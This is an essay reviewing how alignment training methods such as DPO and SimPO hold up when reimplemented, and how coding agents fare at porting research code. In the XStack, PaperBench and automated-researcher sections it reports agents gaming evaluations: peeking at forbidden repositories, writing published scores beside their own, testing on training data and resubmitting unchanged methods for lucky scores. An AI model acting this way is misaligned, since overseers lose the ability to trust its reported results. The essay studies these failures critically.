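The bug in Li's data sampler gave every seed the same data order. After fixing it, he retrained five algorithms at 1.5 billion parameters, with three seeds each. The ranking stayed the same, but the size of the differences changed. SimPO fell from 43.4% to 38.7%, a bigger drop than DPO's, so the gap between them grew from 7.7 points to 10.4. He also repeated some runs at 3 billion parameters but none at 7 billion, so the zero spread between seeds that he reports for some 7-billion-parameter models is not evidence of stability.

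It is also unclear how the bug affected the 100 runs with DPO variants. Li reports that 12 of the 20 methods ended with identical losses for all five seeds. If training was identical, the accuracy scores should have been too, because he generated the answers without randomness. Yet his results show a nonzero spread for every method. The significance tests depend on those spreads, so their p-values warrant caution until someone explains the discrepancy.

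A shared codebase removes differences between programs, but it also exposes every method to the same bugs. In this case the bug affected all the algorithms that train on stored data, so comparing them with one another would not have revealed it. Li noticed it because repeated runs of the same algorithm gave results that were too similar.

Some variants may have had little chance of differing from DPO. Gaikwad (2025), in *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?*, compared the formulas of 33 preference methods and found that ten, including DPO, reduce to the same objective. By his definition, equivalent methods rank answers in the same order and have the same best solution, although training may take a different path towards it. Two of the ten, SPPO and conservative DPO, scored 2.8 and 1.0 points above DPO in Li's runs. If Gaikwad is right, these gaps come from noise, settings or the path of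 training.

His definition leaves out a lot that matters in practice. It puts SimPO and ORPO in the same group, but in Li's comparison SimPO finished last and ORPO first, 15.7 points apart. One likely reason is that ORPO's loss also includes supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answer, which worked well on its own at this model size. An engineer who swapped one method for the other because of their algebraic similarity would have ended up with a very different model.

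### SimPO against DPO

SimPO has the most useful record of any DPO variant here because several groups have compared it with DPO. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big)$$

$|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, so SimPO compares average log-probabilities per token, while DPO compares sums. SimPO has no reference model. The constant $\gamma$ is the target margin between the preferred and rejected answers.

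The original paper claims that SimPO beats DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 7.5 on Arena-Hard, according to the summary in the TRL documentation. Both tests use a judge model to compare answers from different models. Li found that SimPO scored 10.4 points below DPO on mathematics at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.0 points above it at 7 billion. The retained effect is therefore negative at the smaller size and positive at the larger one. Only the sign is meaningful here, because a ratio between mathematics scores and chat win rates has no clear interpretation.

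At 7 billion parameters, whether SimPO or DPO scores higher depends on how the test software reads the answers. SimPO's 2.0-point lead comes from strict matching, which requires the answer in a set format. Under a more flexible rule, SimPO scored 81.0% and DPO 85.0%. Li thinks formatting explains much of SimPO's rise to first place. DPO would have been the better choice at this size for a laboratory that wanted better reasoning rather than better formatting.

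Adapters are another possible cause, because Li trained all weights in the smaller models but only adapters at 7 billion parameters. He tested this at 3 billion parameters, where SimPO scored 6.9% with either kind of training, below the untrained model's 10.7%. Using adapters was therefore not enough to make SimPO the best method at that size. Li lacked the hardware for full training at 7 billion parameters, so adapters could still matter there.

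Poor settings may explain part of the deficit in the smaller models. Li used $\beta = 0.1$ for both methods, but the documentation for PyTorch's SimPO loss, which is based on TRL's version, gives a typical $\beta$ of 2.0 to 2.5. The preferred answer reaches SimPO's target margin when its average log-probability exceeds the rejected answer's by $\gamma/\beta$. With Li's $\gamma$ of 0.5 and a $\beta$ of 2, that difference is 0.25, so the preferred answer's tokens need to be about 1.3 times as probable as the rejected answer's, on a geometric average. With $\beta = 0.1$, the difference is 5, so they need to be about 148 times as probable.

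Li's version may therefore have kept pushing answers apart long after they were well separated. Li says he used each variant's published defaults, but 0.1 is a common value for DPO, where it multiplies a sum over the whole answer. Anyone who adds SimPO to existing DPO code could carry the value over by accident. It is unknown how much of the 10.4 points this accounts for.

In *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA compared methods by training Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used a large reward model as the standard for quality, both to label the training pairs and to score the results. They tuned each method on one set of prompts and tested it on others. Each score is the share of answers that the reward model rated higher than the starting model's.

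On prompts from AlpacaEval, the 8-billion-parameter models scored 71.6% with DPO and 72.0% with SimPO, averaged over three runs. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The 70-billion-parameter models scored 82.2% with DPO and 77.0% with SimPO, with one run each.

| Comparison | Test | SimPO's lead over DPO (points) |
|---|---|---|
| *SimPO*, best reported case | AlpacaEval 2 | +6.4 |
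| Sun and colleagues, 8 billion parameters | AlpacaEval prompts, different judge | +0.4 |
| Sun and colleagues, 70 billion parameters | AlpacaEval prompts, different judge | −5.2 |
| Li, 1.5 billion parameters | GSM8K, strict matching | −10.4 |
| Li, 1.5 billion parameters | MATH | +0.2 |
| Li, 7 billion parameters | GSM8K, strict matching | +2.0 |
| Li, 7 billion parameters | GSM8K, flexible matching | −4.0 |

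Dividing the two leads Sun and colleagues measured by the original lead of 6.4 gives retained effects of about 0.06 and −0.8. These figures are rough because the judge, opponent and models all differ from the original, and 6.4 was the best of several results. They still suggest that a laboratory with a well-tuned version of DPO would gain little by replacing it with SimPO.

The ranking of KTO, a variant that learns from single answers marked good or bad, also changed between studies. KTO scored 2 points above DPO in Li's retrained 1.5-billion-parameter models, but about 9 points below DPO on the AlpacaEval prompts in the NVIDIA study, which used 8-billion-parameter models.

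Sun and colleagues also give a reason to doubt one of the few favourable figures for a reimplemented alignment method, the retained effect of 1.2 for NVIDIA's version of DPO. That figure comes from Shen and colleagues' repeat of the Zephyr recipe and is based on MT-Bench scores. During training, Sun and colleagues' models improved steadily on the reward model's scores, but their MT-Bench scores fluctuated so much that they were almost uninformative.

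This evidence is narrow. Li worked alone, used one model family, and tested mostly on the kind of problem he had trained the models on. The five algorithms he compared at 1.5 billion parameters differed by up to 19.3 points on GSM8K, but by at most 0.54 points on MATH, a harder set of problems, and 0.47 points on general reasoning tests. None of these tests covers refusals, honesty or flattery.

### Safety methods under new conditions

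Independent tests matter more for safety methods than for mathematics training, because a safety method that fails unnoticed leaves people trusting a model they shouldn't. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) says independent replications are uncommon in mainstream AI research. It calls for alignment researchers to make hostile replication the default, with separate teams trying to break each result, and to treat findings as provisional until they survive it.

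*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) comes close to a controlled comparison of reimplemented methods. It tests a family of methods that train a model to behave consistently. It uses several kinds of test model, each with a different fault, and compares how often each model misbehaved before and after training.

| Fault in the test model | Mean change in misbehaviour (points) |
|---|---|
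| Reward hacking (cheating to get a high score) | −9.1 |
| Emergent misalignment (broad misbehaviour after narrow training) | −1.8 |
| Spurious correlation (relying on an irrelevant cue) | −0.3 |
| Sycophancy (flattering the user) | +4.2 |

The method can reduce one fault and worsen another, much as SimPO can help or hurt depending on model size. A laboratory that tested its own version only on reward hacking would conclude that the method worked, and might then apply it to a flattering model and make that model worse. Results also varied so much between runs that a single training run would be a poor test of whether a reimplementation was sound. The version that reduced reward hacking most lowered it by 27.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 28.6, and about a fifth of the runs increased it.

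*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic data to a model's pretraining mix improves its alignment, and that this benefit adds to the benefit of later training. The paper presents ease of adoption as an advantage, because the method needs no new algorithm or architecture.

But even when a method is easy to code, its benefit may not carry over to a new setting. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examines a related approach, which adds alignment data in a stage between pretraining and post-training. The approach improved an existing post-training process under favourable conditions, but it was inconsistent for behaviours that the training couldn't demonstrate directly, and small amounts of conflicting data later in training could override it. The researchers expect such conditions in realistic frontier training. Their main experiments used one fairly simple setting,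 mostly with one seed per experimental condition, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

The midtraining work doesn't replicate the pretraining result, because the two methods act at different stages. The published summaries of the consistency and midtraining experiments also don't report both an original gain and a new one on the same measure. They show that a safety method's effect can shrink or reverse, but not how much of the original effect remains, so they can't be compared with the figures for DPO and SimPO.

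Activation oracles come closer to such a pair, since they were tested on both open models and Claude Haiku 3.5. In the test on invented people, varied training data helped the open models but had almost no effect on Claude Haiku 3.5. The same team ran both experiments, so this was not an independent replication.

### Four causes of a smaller gain

When a reimplemented method improves results less than its paper reported, the code may be wrong, the settings may not suit the new setup, the method may work less well on the new model or data, or the original gain may have been partly due to noise or overfitting to the test. These causes call for different responses, since searching for a bug won't help if the original gain was noise.

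Suppose a paper reports a gain of 10 points and the laboratory's version gains 3. Four experiments would separate the causes:

1. **Rerun the original.** The engineers run the researchers' code on the original model and data, with new seeds and fresh test questions. If the gain is 8 points, the other 2 were noise or overfitting.
2. **Replace only the code.** They run their own version on the same model and data, with the original settings. If it also gains 8 points, they have found no coding error that affects the result.
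3. **Change the model and data.** They move their version to the laboratory's own setup and keep the original settings. The gain falls to 3 points. Changing the model first and the data afterwards would show which matters more.
4. **Tune the settings.** They search for better settings for both the method and the baseline, with the same number of trials each. If the gain rises to 6 points, poor settings had cost 3, and the new model or data accounts for the remaining 2.

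In this example, the retained effect is 0.3 before tuning and 0.6 after. The tuned version keeps 75% of the 8 points that were real.

Each experiment needs a baseline and several seeds. Engineers should also repeat the second experiment with the parallelism they plan to use, because some bugs appear only on many processors. For example, code that mishandles a vocabulary split across processors would pass a test on a single processor. Such a test can also miss numerical mismatches between the training and generation software.

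Tuning can itself cause overfitting. If 25 configurations are equally good and their scores vary only by chance, the best will score about two standard deviations above the average. With the 2.27-point spread that Li reports for DPO, this chance variation would look like a gain of about 4.5 points. The engineers therefore need to rerun the best configuration with new seeds. Testing on separate prompts, as Sun and colleagues did, guards against settings that suit only one set of questions.

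The published comparisons cover only parts of this sequence. The Google and Tencent studies consisted mainly of the third experiment. The Google team's letters to inventors partly substituted for the second, and its work on the Universal Transformer was one case of the fourth. Zhao and colleagues also retrained their baseline on a different make of processor and got 48.21% instead of 48.20%, which makes a general hardware fault unlikely. The NVIDIA comparison included tuning, and Li tried to separate the effect of model size from that of using adapters.

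The main experiments in these four studies don't rerun the inventors' own code in its original setting, so they can't show whether a real gain failed to transfer or never existed. Audits such as *ReproBridge* do rerun original code, but they don't move the method to a new stack. Huang and colleagues' reimplementation of OpenAI's summarization work shows how much effort that move alone takes for RLHF.

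### Shared settings and new methods

Shared settings could be unfair to new methods, because engineers have spent years adjusting learning rates and schedules to suit the standard design. Tuning closed more than half of the Universal Transformer's deficit, and Li's SimPO may have done worse because its $\beta$ was unsuitable. Even Narang and colleagues changed the optimizer for two techniques that did badly with the usual one.

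"Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?" argues that truly useful changes should be "reasonably hyperparameter-agnostic", meaning that they should help without special settings. It adds that if settings were the main problem, a few of the methods would have suited the shared ones by luck, but very few produced a gain. The argument from luck is weak because people had chosen the shared settings for models close to the baseline, not at random.

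The argument from usefulness is stronger, at least for pretraining. A laboratory can't repeat its largest pretraining run 25 times to find the right settings for a new attention method, so it needs a change that works at the first attempt. A comparison with fixed settings tests for this. HybridNorm would have been a poor choice for such a laboratory, even if a better learning rate might have improved its results.

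Alignment training is usually much cheaper, so the reply is weaker there. Li estimates that all his runs and tests took about 235 processor-hours and cost about $705. Frontier models cost far more to train, but NVIDIA's researchers still tuned several methods on a 70-billion-parameter model. A laboratory that adopts an alignment method can also adjust it, as Meta did when it changed the DPO loss. A comparison with fixed settings rules out such changes, so it probably understates what a determined team could get from a method.

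Unlimited tuning would mislead in the other direction, because enough trials will make almost any method look good. A fairer comparison would fix the number of trials instead of the settings, and give the baseline as many as the new method. Researchers could then report the gain after one trial, five trials and 25. A team with time for only a few runs could see whether the method was worth rewriting, and a team with more resources could judge how much more tuning would help.

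## Tests of coding agents that reimplement papers

Coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs with little supervision, could affect whether laboratories reuse research code or reimplement methods. If an agent can rewrite a method for a few dollars, a laboratory has less reason to work with awkward research code. But an agent can also repair that code, which makes reuse easier. The better choice depends on which job agents do better and how much work it takes to check the result.

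### PaperBench

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reimplement research without the original code. The OpenAI team chose 20 prominent papers from ICML 2024, including one on DPO and toxic language. An agent receives the paper and some clarifications from its authors, then writes all the code itself. It may search the internet but may not look at the authors' repository. Agents broke this rule in ten of 646 runs, which were scored zero.

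The team runs each finished program on a fresh machine, and an AI judge grades it against a rubric that one of the paper's authors helped to write. The rubric is a tree with the paper's overall contribution at the top, and each branch divides into smaller requirements until each can be graded pass or fail. The 20 rubrics have 8,316 of these pass-or-fail requirements. Each one covers whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper. Each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it. If the three kinds of requirement had equal weight, an agent that wrote perfect code but never ran it would score 33%, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that the agent reproduced half the findings.

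In the main 2025 test, the best agent that was allowed to finish early used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2% under the same conditions, and 24.4% when the software stopped it from finishing early. On three of the papers, people who had or were working towards machine-learning PhDs scored 41.4% after 48 hours, counting their best of three attempts at each paper, while o1 scored 26.6%. When the automated judge graded only the code, without running it, o1 scored 43.4%. Agents were much better at writing plausible code than at getting the paper's results from it. The judge agreed with human graders on about 83% of requirements.

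These scores are for old models, but the review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (September 2026) found no later results for the comparison with humans. The closest newer test is *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), with 93 tasks from several scientific fields. GPT-6 Astra, the best agent, averaged 59% but passed the 90% threshold for a full reproduction on only 13 tasks. It scored 73% for modelling, 69% for execution and 53% for validation. The tasks differ from PaperBench's, so the rise from 21% to 59% doesn't measure progress. In both tests, agents scored lowest when they had to produce and verify results.

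### Translation from PyTorch to JAX

A laboratory can usually give an agent the original code as well as the paper. In *T2J-BENCH*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with alignment methods by asking agents to port PyTorch repositories to JAX. Of the 63 tasks, 45 combined one of 15 model families with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or PPO. Each finished port couldn't use PyTorch. The researchers ran it on fixed inputs and compared its losses, gradients and training behaviour with values recorded from the original.

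The score is the share of structural checks passed, multiplied by the average of numerical and behavioural similarity. A port that passed every structural check, with similarities of 0.7 and 0.9, would therefore score 0.8. The agents below all used Claude Opus 5 but ran it in different software:

| Software | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.854 | 0.784 | 0.538 |
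| OpenCode | 0.807 | 0.839 | 0.597 |
| TwinHarness | 0.821 | 0.851 | 0.620 |
| Feng and colleagues' own solution | 0.966 | 0.965 | 0.988 |

PPO was the hardest method for agents, although the last row shows that a nearly perfect port was possible. The difficulty is consistent with the long list of details that Huang and colleagues needed to rebuild OpenAI's summarization work.

Feng and colleagues built TwinHarness, which makes the agent repeatedly run the original program and compare it with the port. Without such comparisons, a second round of editing in OpenCode lowered the average score from 0.676 to 0.628 and damaged 22 of the 63 ports, compared with two when the agent used TwinHarness.

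*XStack* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also changed the hardware. Agents had to move 20 PyTorch repositories from Nvidia processors to Google's TPUs and reproduce each repository's result without knowing what it was. None of the repositories implements an alignment method, although several train language models. Claude Opus 5 succeeded with 15 and GPT-5.6-sol with nine. Across seven agents, 44 of 140 attempts (31%) succeeded.

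In an earlier test that changed only the framework, GPT-5.5 passed 116 of 117 checks on 12 repositories. Cai and colleagues conclude that translation alone isn't the hard part. This seems too optimistic for DPO and PPO, since Feng and colleagues also kept the same kind of hardware and found large gaps. The two tests used different models, repositories and checks, so they don't show how much of the difficulty comes from TPUs.

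In XStack, AI judges rejected 56 of the 102 results that reached the target. In 21 of those cases, the agent had got around a benchmark rule by rebuilding code it wasn't allowed to change, which a laboratory might not mind. Other cases would matter to any laboratory. One agent wrote the published score into its results beside its own, and another tested a model on its training data. A laboratory that checked only the final number could have accepted both.

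Claude Opus 5 did best partly because it ran the full experiment and compared its result with the published one before finishing. That made it expensive. Excluding the cost of processors, it used about $92 in model fees per repository, compared with $16 for GPT-5.6-sol.

### The Bun port

A much larger port succeeded in May 2026. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner supervised the work alone, with up to 64 copies of Claude running at once, and merged the new version after 11 days. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

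Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, so this is a company's account of its own product. Willison provided outside support for one part of it when he searched his copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun, and found the names of 563 Rust source files.

Bun's developers had already written its tests in TypeScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig version and the Rust port. On one Linux system, the tests made about 1.39 million checks. Each check has a definite right answer, and the agent can use a failure to work out where to look. Within two days of the first full test run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the port once every test passed, with none skipped or deleted.

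The port still introduced 19 known faults. One came from a difference between two similar commands for checking an assumption. Zig's version always runs the code inside the check, but Rust's version removes that code from the released program. In one place that code also updated a list, so the released program skipped the update. Debug builds still worked, which made the fault easy to miss.

A reimplemented training method can't be tested for an exact match, because different seeds and rounding can make two correct versions produce different models. For makemore, a small language-model project, the published loss is about 1.92. When Cai and colleagues ran the original code eight times, the loss averaged 1.989 with a standard deviation of 0.017, so the original code would have failed a test that required 1.92. They accepted any loss up to 2.023, two standard deviations above the average. If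 losses follow a normal distribution, a reimplementation with a bug that raises the average by 0.017 would still pass about 84% of the time.

Safety training is harder to test because the score is only a stand-in for the behaviour people care about. A model can refuse the harmful requests in a test and still comply with others.

### Automated alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents chose and changed the methods themselves. Teams of five agents, all using Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten faults, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. An agent read the literature, wrote a training program, trained a model for about 30 minutes on one processor and received its scores. It could keep trying for up to 48 hours. Many of the programs were new versions of published methods. Of the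 programs for power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, mostly DPO.

For each fault, the agents worked on three to five benchmarks. A method's score is the geometric mean of the share of the gap to perfect performance that it closes on each benchmark. Closing 40%, 40% and 10% of three gaps gives a score of about 25%, and a method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero. The top method for every fault also improved a benchmark that the agents hadn't seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

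The comparison with humans is much weaker. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each. The best agent method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat this as a direct comparison. They also note that researchers at frontier laboratories might have done better.

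They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 made the final judgment on suspected cases, and it could have missed other cheating if it shared a weakness with the agents.

In one experiment with a near-frontier model, Claude Sonnet 5 took about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent could only create training data, not propose new training methods, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether agents can rewrite a method inside a laboratory's training stack.

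### Human review

Somebody still has to check the code that agents write quickly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double their output with AI. After ten months, output, measured by completed pull requests (proposed code changes) per engineer, had nearly doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI.

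The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Automated review came to cover more changes than human review, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat. He and colleagues studied one company, which didn't assign AI tools at random, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

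The flat reversal rate is less reassuring for training methods than for ordinary software. Users complain when a button stops working, and a developer reverses the change, but a safety method could lose a third of its effect without anyone noticing that a change should be reversed. A laboratory that used agents to rewrite ten methods would also need reviewers who understand both the methods and its training stack, and such people are probably scarcer than general programmers.

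### Checks for a rewritten method

Reviewers can leave much of the checking to tests, starting with the cheapest.

The engineers first run the original and the new code on the same saved inputs. For the DPO pair used earlier, with log-ratios of +0.5 and −0.3 and $\beta = 0.1$, both should return a loss of 0.654. The inputs should also include padding, empty answers and answers of different lengths. This check takes seconds and finds swapped answers or wrong averages. It misses faults in the backward pass, such as the broken link in a split vocabulary, because the loss is still correct.

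Comparing gradients finds those faults. The gradient of the DPO loss with respect to the preferred answer's log-ratio is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_w} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,[h_w - h_l]\big)$$

For the same pair, the gradient with respect to the preferred answer's log-ratio is −0.1 × 0.480, or −0.048, and the gradient for the rejected answer is +0.048. Raising the preferred log-ratio by 0.01 should lower the loss by about 0.00048. Engineers should also compare the gradients of the model's weights, using several microbatches, to catch errors in averaging. A match on one batch doesn't rule out a wrong learning-rate schedule, a data loader that repeats examples or a random key that never changes.

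A small replication tests the whole program. The engineers train the original model on the original data with both the original code and the reimplementation, using several seeds, and compare the scores. They rerun the original code because the published figure may be inaccurate, as it was for makemore. If the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 2.27 points, as Li reports for DPO, five runs of each version would probably miss a bug that lowered the score by less than about three points. A replication on one processor also misses bugs that appear only when the model is split across several.

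The last check is a run at the intended size, with the laboratory's own parallelism, precision and text generator. It can reveal memory problems, differences between layouts and training-inference mismatch. A short run misses late failures, such as the collapse that Zhong and colleagues observed after about step 280. The original paper usually has no result at this size to compare with, so a weak gain could come from the code or from several other causes.

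The same agent shouldn't write both the method and its tests from the paper alone, because a misreading would appear in both and the tests would still pass. Testing against values recorded from the original code avoids this, except where that code is wrong.

### More private rewrites or more reuse

Coding agents may make private rewrites routine. Willison (2026) quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who said after the Bun port that "Programming languages used to be LOCK IN, and they're increasingly not so." A laboratory could apply the same reasoning to training frameworks and have an agent write each new method for its own stack. This would avoid new dependencies and the duties that come with them, although a close port could still lead to a licence dispute.

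The other prediction is that agents will make research code easier to clean and reuse, and they already do well at running it. In CORE-Bench, an agent reproduces a paper's results from the paper's code. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, the top score on the benchmark's hardest tasks rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a late-2025 model, and the maintainers then declared the benchmark solved. Wang and colleagues' repairs in *ReproBridge* also made research code much easier for other agents to run. But even after cleaning, code written for one machine doesn't fit a stack that splits the model over thousands of processors, and its licence still applies.

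Laboratories will probably both reimplement more methods and reuse more research code. An agent can repair the original code until it runs, record its outputs and use them to check a private version. Research code would then be more useful as a reference than as a component. The TwinHarness results support this, since running the original code raised Claude Opus 5's average score from 0.649 in Claude Code to 0.723.

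Coding agents save little labour on DPO, because its loss was already quick to rewrite. They could save far more on reinforcement learning methods such as PPO, but their ports of those methods were the least faithful.
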